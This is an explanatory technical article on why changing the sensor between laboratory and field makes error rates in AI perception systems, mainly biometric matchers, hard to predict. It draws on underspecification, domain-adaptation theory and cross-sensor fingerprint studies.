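# Sensor changes between laboratory and field as a source of unpredictable errors in AI perception systems

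## Sensors, recognition systems and how they are tested

An AI perception system turns what a sensor records, such as a fingerprint, a face or a street scene, into a decision, and it learns to do so from data collected by particular sensors. Suppose an employer tunes a fingerprint matcher on one model of reader and later installs a different model at the same door. The matcher then starts rejecting authorized staff, even though the staff and the software are the same.

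A sensor here means the device that turns a finger, face, scene or sound into data, together with its optics and built-in processing. The capture chain is everything between the object and the model's input: lighting, the user's behaviour, the sensor, later processing, compression and cropping. Biometric systems, which recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, are the main examples because their errors are fairly easy to count. Medical scanners, vehicle cameras, lidar (ranging by laser) and microphones have the same problem.

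The problem was already known in 2010, when the US National Research Council's scientific advisory report *Biometric Recognition* noted that fingerprint, iris and voice matching performs worse when the stored and new samples come from different sensors.

### From the finger or face to the model

In an optical fingerprint reader, light enters a glass plate and reflects back to a camera except where a ridge of skin touches the glass, so the ridges appear dark. Pressure widens the ridges in the image, twisting the finger bends them, and dry skin breaks them up. The device determines the size of the window, the number of pixels per inch and much of the noise. The National Research Council gives the example of a change from 300 to 500 pixels per inch. The distance between two ridges half a millimetre apart then increases from about six pixels to ten, so a model trained on one spacing receives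 another unless software rescales the image.

The council considers a change of sensing technology more troublesome than a change of resolution. A capacitive chip, for example, senses the finger electrically rather than with light. Sunlight disturbs many optical scanners, while silicon chips tolerate it but are vulnerable to static discharge, which depends on the humidity of the room. A reader with a different shape also makes people place their fingers differently, which changes how much of the print it captures and how the skin distorts.

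After capture, software sharpens the image, separates the print from its background and extracts features, such as the points where ridges end or fork. It may also compress the image for storage or transmission, which can discard detail.

A face image depends more on its surroundings. Distance and lens determine the face's geometry in the image, a window behind the person leaves the face underexposed, and the lamps and the camera's colour correction shift the skin tones. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that many phones detect a face and then focus and expose for it, whereas almost all security cameras, body-worn cameras and cash-machine cameras record the scene without detecting faces.

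Software then finds the face, usually rotates and crops it, and shrinks it to the size that the neural network accepts. That size is often 112 by 112 pixels, while a phone photograph may have 3,000 by 4,000. Shrinking the image removes pores and single hairs, but differences between cameras in exposure, colour, perspective and heavy blur remain.

Two units of the same product may also behave differently. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the general part of the international standard for biometric tests, notes slight differences between units of the same sensor and describes larger ones as likely between versions or types. It also lists wear, dirt and replacement of the sensor among the factors that affect results.

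### Scores, thresholds and errors

To enrol someone, a biometric system captures a sample, processes it and stores the result as that person's reference. At the next visit, it captures a new sample and compares it with the reference to compute a comparison score, which measures how similar the two are. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. To search a database, the system repeats the comparison against many references.

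Developers of face recognition software choose their own scales for the score, and the National Academies mention ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 19,000 and 0.6 to 0.9. No standard governs what the values mean, and none of them is a probability that two photographs show the same person. A low score can come from two different people or from a bad picture of the right one. A threshold can therefore become unreliable when the sensor changes, because whoever set it had only the scores from certain images to go by.

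A small count shows how the errors relate. Say 1,000 enrolled employees each try the door once.

- For 20 of them the reader obtains no usable sample. These are failures to acquire, 2% of attempts, and no comparison takes place.
- Of the 980 comparisons of an employee with their own reference, 49 fall short of the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is 49/980, or 5%.
- The tester also compares samples from different people 30,000 times and finds 30 matches. The false match rate (FMR) is 30/30,000, or 0.1%.

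A lower threshold would let in more staff but also more strangers. At some threshold, the share of staff wrongly rejected equals the share of strangers wrongly accepted, and that shared value, say 1.5%, is the equal error rate (EER).

However, the FNMR includes only 49 of the 69 people turned away at the door. ISO/IEC require testers to exclude failures to acquire from the FNMR and FMR but to count them as rejections by the system as a whole. They also note that stricter quality control can reduce both kinds of comparison error but cause more failures to acquire. A new reader could therefore improve the FNMR and still lock out more staff.

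The EER can mislead in a similar way. Write the two error rates on sensor *s* at threshold *t* as

FNMR*ₛ*(*t*) = P(score ≤ *t* | same person, sensor *s*)

FMR*ₛ*(*t*) = P(score > *t* | different people, sensor *s*)

and imagine that reader B lowers every score by the same amount *c* compared with reader A. Then FNMR_B(*t*) = FNMR_A(*t* + *c*) and FMR_B(*t*) = FMR_A(*t* + *c*). The EER does not move, because the scores of matching and non-matching pairs lie as far apart as before. But at the old threshold the door rejects more of the right people and admits fewer of the wrong ones, exactly as if somebody had raised the threshold by *c*. An administrator who noticed could lower it again. If the new reader instead makes the two groups of scores overlap more, a new threshold only trades one error for the other.

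ISO/IEC deprecate the EER as a summary figure and ask for FMR and FNMR to be reported together across the range of thresholds tested. When an experiment varies a factor, they recommend plotting each error rate against the threshold separately for each level of that factor. In a comparison of readers, such a plot would show whether the scores have shifted, spread out or both. Much sensor research still reports an EER, but a stable EER across two devices does not prove that one threshold will suit both.

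### Three situations that "a new sensor" can mean

In a cross-sensor comparison, a person enrols on one device and presents themselves at another. At a border, for example, face recognition compares the passport picture, which generally comes from a photograph the applicant supplied, with a new one taken by the gate's camera. Mismatch between the two samples causes problems, and the National Research Council names four sources of it: changes in the sensor's resolution and operating behaviour, in its technology, in the user interface and in the surroundings. Re-enrolling everybody on the new device removes much of the mismatch, but is slow and expensive for a large population.

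Re-enrolment does not help a model that was trained on data from one sensor and now receives data from another. Both samples may then come from the new device and match each other well while neither resembles the training data. A sensor is called unseen if it supplied no training or tuning data, and the resulting difference in statistics between training data and data in use is a form of distribution shift. The National Academies write that developers rarely train face recognition models on data from the place where a system will operate. Many perception systems, such as those that detect disease in a scan or pedestrians in a video frame, store no references, so a mismatch with the training data is the only version of the problem they can have.

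Some systems use one model and one threshold for several kinds of sensor, and their average error rate can hide large differences between those sensors. If 90% of attempts go through readers with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2% and 10% through readers with an FNMR of 20%, the overall rate is 3.8%, but people who use the worse readers fail ten times as often as everyone else. A separate threshold for each kind of reader might help, provided the system knows which reader took the sample and, for a cross-sensor comparison, which one took the reference.

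A fingerprint system can work with different scanner models. The National Research Council reports that police booking sites in the United States chose freely among certified scanners with no known change in error rates. This finding carries some weight because the FBI's fingerprint system was very large at the time. It is limited, though, because certification narrows the differences between devices before anyone buys them, and "no known change" is weaker evidence than a measurement that found no change.

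### What each kind of test can vary

ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of performance test, which differ in how much of the capture chain they include and how much control the tester has over the sensor.

A technology test runs algorithms on stored samples. It can be very large, and anyone with the same data can repeat it exactly. It can compare sensors only if they were used in the collection and somebody recorded which device took each sample. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the identity of the sensors "may or may not be known". A technology test also cannot measure failed captures, because only successful captures produce stored images. Software may still fail to extract features from a poor image, and testers count that as a failure to acquire.

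A scenario test puts volunteers in front of complete systems in a simulated setting, as the US homeland security trials of camera systems do. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007), the part of the series on technology and scenario tests, assigns algorithms to technology tests and the combination of sensors and algorithms to scenario tests. In a scenario test, the tester can therefore change the capture device on purpose. ISO/IEC's *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021) also treats the device's design, position or condition as a factor to study. But each complete system has its own sensor and software, so a difference in performance between two systems does not by itself show which part caused it.

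*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two face-capture kiosks with 624 volunteers. One kiosk failed to acquire a usable image of more than 20 times as many people as the other. The team then ran a freely available face detector, of the type inside the worse kiosk, on the better kiosk's images and obtained similar failure rates, which points to the detector rather than the camera as the cause. The same detector showed no such problem on carefully posed enrolment photographs, so a technology test using such photographs would have missed it.

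An operational test measures a system in real use with its real users. The experimenter has little control over the sensors on site, though replacing or extending the system may produce an unplanned comparison between sensors. The results are hard to repeat. Often the system supplies only its decisions, without scores, and nobody can be certain whether a rejected person was who they claimed to be. Operators still need such tests to monitor systems in the field and to predict performance as the number of devices grows, and the part of the series by ISO/IEC (2012) serves both purposes. Another part, by ISO/IEC (2008), covers interoperability between capture devices in both technology and scenario tests.

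### The claim under examination

A matcher's score on one sensor does not determine its error on another. Two matchers can have the same false match and false non-match rates on reader A but different rates on reader B, which the theory of underspecification explains. A single matcher tested only on reader A can also do well on reader B and badly on reader C.

The claim that errors are unpredictable on a new sensor is different from the claim that they rise. If every unfamiliar reader doubled the FNMR, a buyer could forecast the new rate by multiplying the laboratory figure by two. If instead some readers halved the FNMR while others quadrupled it, the laboratory figure would be of very little use to the buyer of one particular reader, whatever the average change. There is plenty of evidence that errors rise, and it is easy to produce. It is harder to find evidence that nobody could have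 forecast the size or direction of the change, and an experiment with one pair of sensors can hardly provide it.

In principle, a change can increase different kinds of error. ISO/IEC observe that disturbances usually degrade the sample and raise the false non-match rate or the number of failures to acquire, but that noisy images sometimes produce spurious matches and raise the false match rate. Even an improved component can make the whole system perform worse. The National Research Council describes how this can happen when an upgraded face detector finds more faces in more poses and so passes more partial and turned faces to the matcher.

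Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez-Aguilar and Ortega-Garcia (2005), in *Sensor Interoperability and Fusion in Signature Verification*, found an asymmetry of this sort when 53 people signed on both a Hewlett-Packard and a Toshiba tablet computer. Enrolling people on one tablet and testing them on the other clearly worsened the results when the test signatures came from the Toshiba, but made little difference when they came from the Hewlett-Packard. Enrolling each person with signatures from both devices, an obvious remedy, improved results for test signatures from the Hewlett-Packard and worsened them for those from the Toshiba. The researchers already knew that the Hewlett-Packard sampled the pen at an uneven rate, and they suggest this as the cause. The explanation is plausible, and the uneven sampling might have warned them of a problem, but it would not have told them how large the loss would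 be.

A larger test on the original sensor makes the error estimate more precise only for that sensor. Under the ISO/IEC rule of thumb, 30 errors in independent trials put the true rate within 30% of the observed one with 90% confidence, so the FMR of 0.1% in the example above would lie between 0.07% and 0.13%. Real trials reuse the same people, so their estimates are less certain. Another million comparisons on reader A would narrow its interval without reducing the uncertainty about reader B.

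Results on reader A can still be useful if the claim is true. They may well rule out a hopeless matcher, and they may correlate with results elsewhere. Testing on reader B can measure the error there, within the usual limits of sample size and of how well the test resembles real use. A method that could predict B's error rate to within a useful margin from A's results and a description of B, before anyone had used B, would count against the practical form of the claim.

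## Why data from one sensor cannot fix the error on another

Write *z* for the object in front of the sensor, for example a fingertip on a glass plate, and *g*ₛ for everything that sensor *s* does to it, including noise and built-in processing. The model receives the image

*x* = *g*ₛ(*z*)

and returns an answer *f*(*x*). Its error on sensor *s* is the probability that *f*(*g*ₛ(*z*)) is wrong. A developer who has only reader A trains and tests on images of the form *g*_A(*z*). Those images leave open what *f* returns for an image that A could not have produced, and reader B may produce hardly anything else.

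Two models that give the same answers on all of sensor A's images therefore get the same result in every test on A, however large the test. They can still respond differently to a change of sensor, because *s* had the same value throughout training. A matcher has a further problem, since data from A contain only A–A pairs. Results on those pairs don't determine the error rate for A–B pairs, which occur if the old references stay in use, or for B–B pairs, which occur if everyone re-enrols.

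### Two rules with the same score

A hypothetical spoof detector, software that decides whether a finger is live or fake, measures the texture and contrast of each image. On reader A, the two values are equal in every image. They are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for live fingers and −1 for fakes. Half the fingers are live. A texture rule accepts a finger if its texture is above zero, and a contrast rule does the same with contrast. Each rule is right 84.1% of the time, because that share of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean.

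Reader B lowers contrast by 2 and leaves texture alone, so the texture rule's accuracy stays at 84.1%. For the contrast rule, live fingers centre on −1 and fakes on −3, so it accepts only 15.9% of live fingers and rejects 99.9% of fakes. Its accuracy falls to about 58%. The two rules agreed on every image from reader A, so no test on that reader could have distinguished them.

A trained model would more likely mix the features and accept a finger when *w* × texture + (1 − *w*) × contrast is above zero. On A, every value of *w* gives the same answers. On B, the results depend heavily on it:

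| Rule | Live fingers accepted on B | Fakes rejected on B | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only (*w* = 1) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Equal mix (*w* = 0.5) | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Contrast only (*w* = 0) | 15.9% | 99.9% | 57.9% |
| Twice texture minus contrast (*w* = 2) | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% |

The contrast rule and the rule with *w* = 2 are equally accurate on B, but one locks out most of the staff while the other lets in 84% of the fakes. Data from A therefore cannot determine the direction or the size of the change.

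The outcome is different if texture and contrast vary independently around the same means. Each feature alone still gives 84.1% on A, but a rule on their sum gives 92.1%, and any competent training procedure will find it. On B that rule falls to 74.9%, below the texture rule, so a developer who chose the model with the best score on A would have the worse one for B. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, in which the best model for the training data depends on a feature that does not hold elsewhere. They call it underspecification when training could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source, as with the different values of *w*.

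### Errors at a fixed threshold

A matcher can fail in a similar way even when it ranks most pairs as before. Suppose its scores on reader A are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for different people and 6 for the same person. A threshold of 3.09 gives an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 0.18%. Now suppose the means are 0.5 and 4.5 on reader B and −0.5 and 3.5 on reader C, with the same threshold.

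| Reader | Mean score, different people | Mean score, same person | FMR | FNMR | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.13% |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.48% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| C | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.017% | 34% | 2.3% |

At the old threshold, false matches are about five times as common on reader B as on A, and false non-matches are more than forty times as common. An administrator can restore the false match rate of 0.1% by raising the threshold to 3.59, but the false non-match rate then rises to 18%. Readers B and C have the same equal error rate, yet at the old threshold B rejects one in thirteen genuine users and C rejects a third. A's scores don't determine where the mean scores will lie on B or C.

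Real systems can have both a moved threshold and a greater overlap. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers tested it on 1,744 photographs from another collection, which hospitals had taken with a single model of Topcon camera. The share of patients needing referral that the network detected fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, while the share of other patients it correctly cleared rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. This suggests that the threshold had become too strict.

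But the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a diseased eye scores higher than a healthy one, also fell, from 0.984 to 0.795. Agreement with the human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, dropped from 0.873 to 0.455. New cut-off points based on labels from the second collection raised it only to 0.583. The patients and the grading protocol differed as well as the camera, so these figures do not measure the effect of the camera alone. The team did isolate the effect of one step between the camera and the network, a contrast correction. Without it, the same network's agreement with the graders on the same photographs fell further, to 0.326.

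### What a guarantee would need

Learning theory does offer an upper limit on the error under new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for classifiers with two possible answers. In the notation used here, with A as the source of the training data and B as the new sensor, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model *h* in a class *H*:

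ε_B(*h*) ≤ ε_A(*h*) + ½ *D̂*(A, B) + 4 √[(2*k* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*] + λ

- ε_A(*h*) is the model's error on A. Estimating it takes labelled images from A and nothing from B.
- *D̂*(A, B) is the divergence. For any two models in *H*, count how often they disagree on A's images and how often on B's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates. Measuring it takes images from B, but no labels.
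- The square root is an allowance for estimating the divergence from only *m* images per sensor. It grows with *k*, the complexity of the class (its VC dimension), and shrinks as *m* increases, so it also depends on how many images from B there are.
- λ is the smallest total error, on A plus B, that any single model in *H* can achieve. Measuring it takes labelled images from B.

Before anyone has used B, only the error on A is known. The invented spoof detector shows how little the limit may say even when every term is known. Let *H* contain just the texture rule and the contrast rule, and let the supply of images be endless, so that the square root vanishes. The rules never disagree on A and disagree on 42.0% of B's images, which makes half the divergence 0.420. The texture rule has an error of 15.9% on each reader, so λ is 0.317. The limit is

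0.159 + 0.420 + 0.317 = 0.896

for both rules. Their actual errors on B are 15.9% and 42.1%. The bound cannot separate them, because ε_A(*h*) is the only term that depends on the model, and the two models have the same error on A.

A divergence of zero would not be enough either, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. On another reader, live fingers could look exactly as fakes did on A, and fakes as live fingers did. With equal numbers of live and fake fingers, the pooled images would have the same statistics as before, so unlabelled data would reveal no change. Yet the texture rule would be wrong 84.1% of the time, and λ would be 1. Only someone who knew which fingers were live could discover this.

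No manufacturer would sell such a reader. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct labelling of an input to differ little between sources in practice. This is reasonable for fingerprints, since a trained examiner can work with prints from many devices. If the labelling does differ little, λ may well be small for a rich enough class of models. This is still an assumption about B, and methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data have to make a similar one.

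The divergence creates a more practical problem. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of quantity by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If the classes of model involved can do this without a mistake, half the divergence is 1, so the upper limit on the error rate is at least 1 and excludes nothing. Images from two sensors are often easy to tell apart. But the limit describes the worst case, so the model may still do well on B even when the limit is useless.

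### Trained alike, different on a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether underspecification affects a realistic medical system. They took one network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, using retinal photographs from the United States and India. The ten runs used the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the weights in the final stage of training.

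The training photographs came from four types of camera. The team compared the ten networks on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a fifth camera type that had supplied no training data. The AUC varied more between networks on the fifth type. A small test set produces more variation by chance, but the two standard deviations still differed after the team allowed for sampling error (*z* = 2.47, one-sided *p* = 0.007). Two of the networks also had nearly identical calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies of disease) on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration curves clearly diverged on the fifth.

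This early result comes from only ten training runs and one new camera type, which can show that such variation exists but give little idea of its usual size. The people recorded by the fifth camera may also have differed from those recorded by the others.

A larger experiment in the same work used ordinary photographs with artificial distortions. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of which networks would be most accurate under each distortion, and the correlations were compatible with zero. Software made these distortions, so they only imitate a change of camera, but here the objects in the pictures definitely stayed the same.

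The clearest recent follow-up is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, again changing only the seed. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could mainly affect the order of the data and which connections were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error. Somebody choosing a model by its audiobook results would therefore have picked the worst of the six for Common Voice. The result does not isolate the effect of the microphone, because speakers, accents and rooms changed too.

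The seed had a smaller effect in other tests. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* describes five training runs of a network that outlines growths in images of the bowel. The score measures overlap with the true outline, and 1 is perfect. On two familiar datasets the average scores were 0.915 and 0.918, with standard deviations between runs of 0.005 and 0.006. On two other datasets the averages fell to 0.765 and 0.744, and the standard deviations rose to 0.014 and 0.020. The drop in the average was still roughly ten times the standard deviation there. In *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a study of brain scans from outside the training data, the choice of seed affected results for the tumour core as much as the choice between two systems did. For the whole tumour, the seed mattered far less than the choice of system.

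Repeated training can reveal some of the uncertainty about a new sensor, but not necessarily most of it. Five runs can perform similarly on B and still all be much worse than they were on A, by an amount nobody knew beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues call their own method conservative for a related reason, because changing the seed explores only a few of the models that would fit the training data equally well.

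The variation between runs also limits what a buyer can learn from a comparison on the original data. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two methods:

SE² = SE²(test images) + δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations between training runs of each method. More test images reduce only the first term. If both methods vary by one percentage point, which is typical of the medical imaging studies the team consulted, an unlimited test set still leaves a standard error of 1.4 points. Under the normal approximation, a lead of one point then has about one chance in four of being the wrong way round. The team call their simulation preliminary, and they expect less variation with larger datasets.

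### Models that recognise the camera

The hypothetical spoof detector used contrast, which really did differ between live and fake fingers on reader A. A model can also learn to use traces the sensor leaves in the data. Suppose a laboratory recorded most of its live fingers on reader A and most of its fakes on reader B. A detector could score well on this data by recognising the reader, but it would then reject live fingers on B.

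General-purpose networks pick up such traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They covered 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on pairs of images and text, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

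To see whether this matters, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder received one photograph as a query and had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. Some encoders were almost always right when all the wrong photographs came from the other type of camera. The success rate of such an encoder could fall below 85% when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder may thus rank a photograph of a different object taken with the same type of camera above a photograph of the same object taken with another type.

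The harm depended on how the traces were distributed across the stored images. In a separate test on image processing, Ramos and colleagues gave all the stored images one setting, such as a level of JPEG compression, and the test image another. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but it changed much more when either the stored images with the right label or those with wrong labels shared the test image's setting.

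The same research groups later traced this sensitivity to the training data. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard collection of photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and linked each class of object to one setting. They varied how often images received their class's setting and trained a new network for each variation. As the link became stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link and fell on the original test images. A developer who held back part of the linked data for testing would have seen only the improvement.

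They found a similar pattern with real cameras. They drew three sets of 6.4 million photographs each from a large captioned collection. The sets differed in how strongly the subject of a picture was associated with the camera's manufacturer and settings. The type of camera interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and networks trained on the set with the weakest association were the best at recognising what the pictures showed.

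### What narrows the range of errors

All this shows that the error on B could be almost anything, not that it will vary that widely in practice. In a theoretical example by D'Amour and colleagues, two simple networks with different random weights have the same error on the original data, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, triples its error and hardly affects the other's. Nobody chooses a fingerprint reader to harm a particular model, and manufacturers design readers to show the same ridges.

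Knowledge of the physics can narrow the range a great deal. An engineer who knew that reader B lowers contrast by 2 could calculate the fall to 58% before installing the reader, or avoid the fall by adding 2 to every contrast value. Rescaling images after a change of resolution works the same way. Ben-David and colleagues note that an absolute limit on the error would require a specific relationship between the two sources of data, which their theory deliberately does not assume.

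Epidemic forecasters face a similar problem. From early case numbers they can estimate how fast an infection is growing, but not the transmission rate and the infectious period separately. D'Amour and colleagues show that different combinations of the two can fit the same early data but lead to predicted peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists narrow the possibilities with outside information, such as how long patients remain infectious. Measurements of a sensor's optics and noise could do the same for a perception system, if the manufacturer's built-in processing is also known.

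Partial knowledge can be enough for a useful limit. Suppose that replacing A by B changes no comparison score by more than η. Then any genuine pair that falls below the threshold *t* on B must have scored below *t* + η on A, and a similar argument applies to different people:

FNMR_B(*t*) ≤ FNMR_A(*t* + η)

FMR_B(*t*) ≤ FMR_A(*t* − η)

For the matcher above, η = 0.5 would guarantee an FNMR of at most 0.80% and an FMR of at most 0.48%. With η = 1.5, the limits would be 7.9% and 5.6%. Tests on A give every term on the right-hand side except η, which has to come from physics or from recording the same fingers on both readers.

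A new sensor that discards little information also helps, but mainly after somebody has adjusted the model. Subtracting 2 from every contrast value destroys no information, so moving the contrast rule's threshold from 0 to −2 restores its accuracy to 84.1%. If B instead recorded the same contrast for every finger, no threshold could do better than a coin toss. The initial error is equally surprising in both cases, but a new threshold can correct it only in the first.

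Finally, a developer can train on several sensors, so that *s* no longer has a single value. With equal numbers of images from A and B, the contrast rule averages 71% and the texture rule 84.1%, so training will select the texture rule. This protects against other readers that alter contrast, but not against one that alters texture if none of the training sensors did. D'Amour and colleagues trained their retinal networks on images from four types of camera, and the networks still diverged on a fifth. The training photographs used by Boumeshed and colleagues also came from several clinics and cameras.

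An uneven mixture of data from different sensors can also teach a model to recognise the sensor. Stojnić and colleagues considerably reduced this sensitivity by randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training, which requires no new cameras.

The speech experiments suggest that the variety of training data may matter more than the quantity. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, differences between seeds in how unequally the model treated groups of speakers grew by 37%. When they increased it to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the seed had much less influence. It affected these inequalities more than a major design setting did in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours. Another experiment changed the mixture while keeping the number of recordings constant,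 and its results were similar but it was too small to be conclusive.

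## Experiments that record the same fingers and eyes on several sensors

In theory, the error on a new sensor could be almost anything. Experiments can measure how much it changes in practice, and the cleanest ones collect samples from the same people on every sensor.

Experiments that record the same fingers or eyes on several sensors were rare when Ross and Jain published *Biometric Sensor Interoperability* in 2004. They noted that the organisers of the Fingerprint Verification Competition of 2002, a public contest between matchers, had images from three commercial sensors but compared only images from the same sensor. Ross and Jain's own case study used two readers, one optical and one capacitive. Mason, Gashi and colleagues (2014), in *Interoperability between Fingerprint Biometric Systems*, quote its equal error rates (EERs) as 6.14% on the optical reader, 10.39% on the capacitive one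 and 23.13% for comparisons across the two. These figures are out of date, since the readers and software are more than twenty years old. But they gave later researchers a pattern to check, in which error rates are much higher across two readers than on either one alone.

Having the same people use both readers keeps a difference between groups, such as drier or more worn fingers in one of them, from being mistaken for a difference between readers. It also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that among 494 people, reader A wrongly rejects 10 and reader B wrongly rejects 20. With two separate groups of that size, the difference of 10 would have a standard error of about √(10 + 20) = 5.5. If the same people used both readers and 8 were rejected by both, then 2 were rejected only by A and 12 only by B. The standard error falls to about √(2 + 12) = 3.7, because the 8 people rejected by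 both do not affect the difference.

Recording the same fingers and eyes on every sensor does not cancel out changes between captures, such as fingers drying or people learning how hard to press. Researchers can even out these effects by varying the order of the sensors from person to person, but the largest studies of fingerprint readers and iris cameras described here kept the order fixed.

### Why one finger gives different prints

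*A Large-Scale Study of Fingerprint Matching Systems for Sensor Interoperability Problem* (AlShehri, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) compared magnified prints of the same finger from different sensors. The overall flow of the ridges and the minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, stayed the same. But pores were visible in only some images, and the ridges changed in width and outline. Minutiae therefore give a matcher stable features to compare across sensors, while texture and pores may not.

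But a sensor can record only the minutiae that touch it. One capacitive chip in their study produces images of 144 by 144 pixels at 500 pixels per inch, which cover a square of skin about 7 mm wide, so two touches may record different parts of the fingertip. On other readers, the user swipes the finger across a narrow strip.

The sensing method also adds defects. Capacitive chips are prone to noise and grid patterns, and salt from sweat disturbs them. In some optical devices, light travels farther from one part of the fingertip than from another, which can blur part of the print or make it wider at one end. Pressed prints are also distorted because skin is elastic, as Michael Garris, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out in SecureIDNews' *NIST working on contactless fingerprint tech*. This distortion varies across the print, so moving or enlarging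 the whole image does not remove it. Some researchers have tried to model it with flexible surfaces called thin-plate splines.

Contactless devices photograph the finger instead. In *Interoperability Assessment 2019*, Libert, Grantham and colleagues (2020) explain why the result differs so much from a pressed print. On a contact reader, a dark line appears where a ridge touches the surface, so the line is close to the ridge's true position even if the skin is distorted. In a photograph, light and dark come from reflections and shadows on a curved surface, which the camera projects onto a flat image. Unspecified software then converts the photograph into an image resembling a pressed print. If the finger is turned slightly to one side, the photograph also shows a different part of it, so less of the skin overlaps with the stored print.

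The scale of a photograph can also vary from one capture to the next, so a single correction factor would not help, although it is enough between two contact readers. Most of the contactless devices that Libert and colleagues tested had the correct median scale, but individual captures deviated from it, especially on phones.

### Four optical readers certified by the FBI

In the largest of the optical studies, 494 people gave fingerprints on four readers at West Virginia University in 2012. The readers were relatively similar. All were optical and had a resolution of 500 pixels per inch, and *Automatic Enhancement of Interoperability between Optical Fingerprint Sensors* (Marasco, Lugini and Cukic, 2014) describes them as certified by the FBI. Each person gave two sets of prints on every reader. Mason and colleagues analysed the right index fingers with two commercial matchers, Identix BioEngine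 and BIO-key WEB-key, and with Bozorth3, an open-source matcher from NIST.

The EERs below are percentages. For mixed pairs, each is the average of the two directions, since a person can enrol on either reader.

| Readers | Identix | Bozorth3 | BIO-key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian alone | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| digID alone | 2.47 | 4.41 | 0.72 |
| TouchPrint alone | 1.90 | 1.71 | 0.61 |
| Seek alone | 1.67 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
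| Guardian and digID | 2.95 | 5.03 | 0.93 |
| Guardian and TouchPrint | 2.33 | 2.77 | 0.62 |
| Guardian and Seek | 0.79 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| digID and TouchPrint | 2.96 | 6.72 | 0.68 |
| digID and Seek | 3.04 | 5.37 | 1.05 |
| TouchPrint and Seek | 3.68 | 3.59 | 0.76 |

Mixed pairs usually did worse, but by very different amounts. With Identix, the TouchPrint and the Seek each had an EER below 2% alone, and matching prints from one against prints from the other doubled it. Pairing the Guardian with the Seek gave an EER of 0.79%, less than half that of the Seek alone, so somebody enrolled on a Seek would apparently have matched better on a Guardian than on the Seek itself. Both readers are made by Cross Match, which may be why they work well together. A buyer might have expected that, but probably not that the mixed pair would do better than the Seek alone.

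This result depends on very few people, though. Each reader pair had 494 genuine comparisons in each direction, so 1.67% corresponds to about eight rejected people and 0.79% to about four. A difference of four could easily be chance. For the TouchPrint and the Seek, the number of rejections rises from about eight or nine to about eighteen, which is harder to attribute to chance. Mason and colleagues had not yet carried out significance tests, so they declined to generalise.

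The harm also depended on the matcher. On the TouchPrint alone, the two matchers performed almost equally, with about nine rejections among the 494 people for Identix and eight for Bozorth3. A buyer who chose Bozorth3 on that evidence, then added digID readers but kept the TouchPrint references, would have had about 33 rejections, compared with about 15 with Identix.

BIO-key had the lowest EER for every combination. Its worst result for a mixed pair was 1.22%, with enrolment on the Seek and a new print from the digID. Identix did worse than that on three of the four readers even when the same reader took both prints. Mixing the digID and the TouchPrint did little harm to BIO-key's accuracy, since the resulting EER of 0.68% lies between those of the two readers alone. Mason and colleagues recommend using the same reader throughout where possible and BIO-key where it is not, but they mention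 that BIO-key costs more than the other two.

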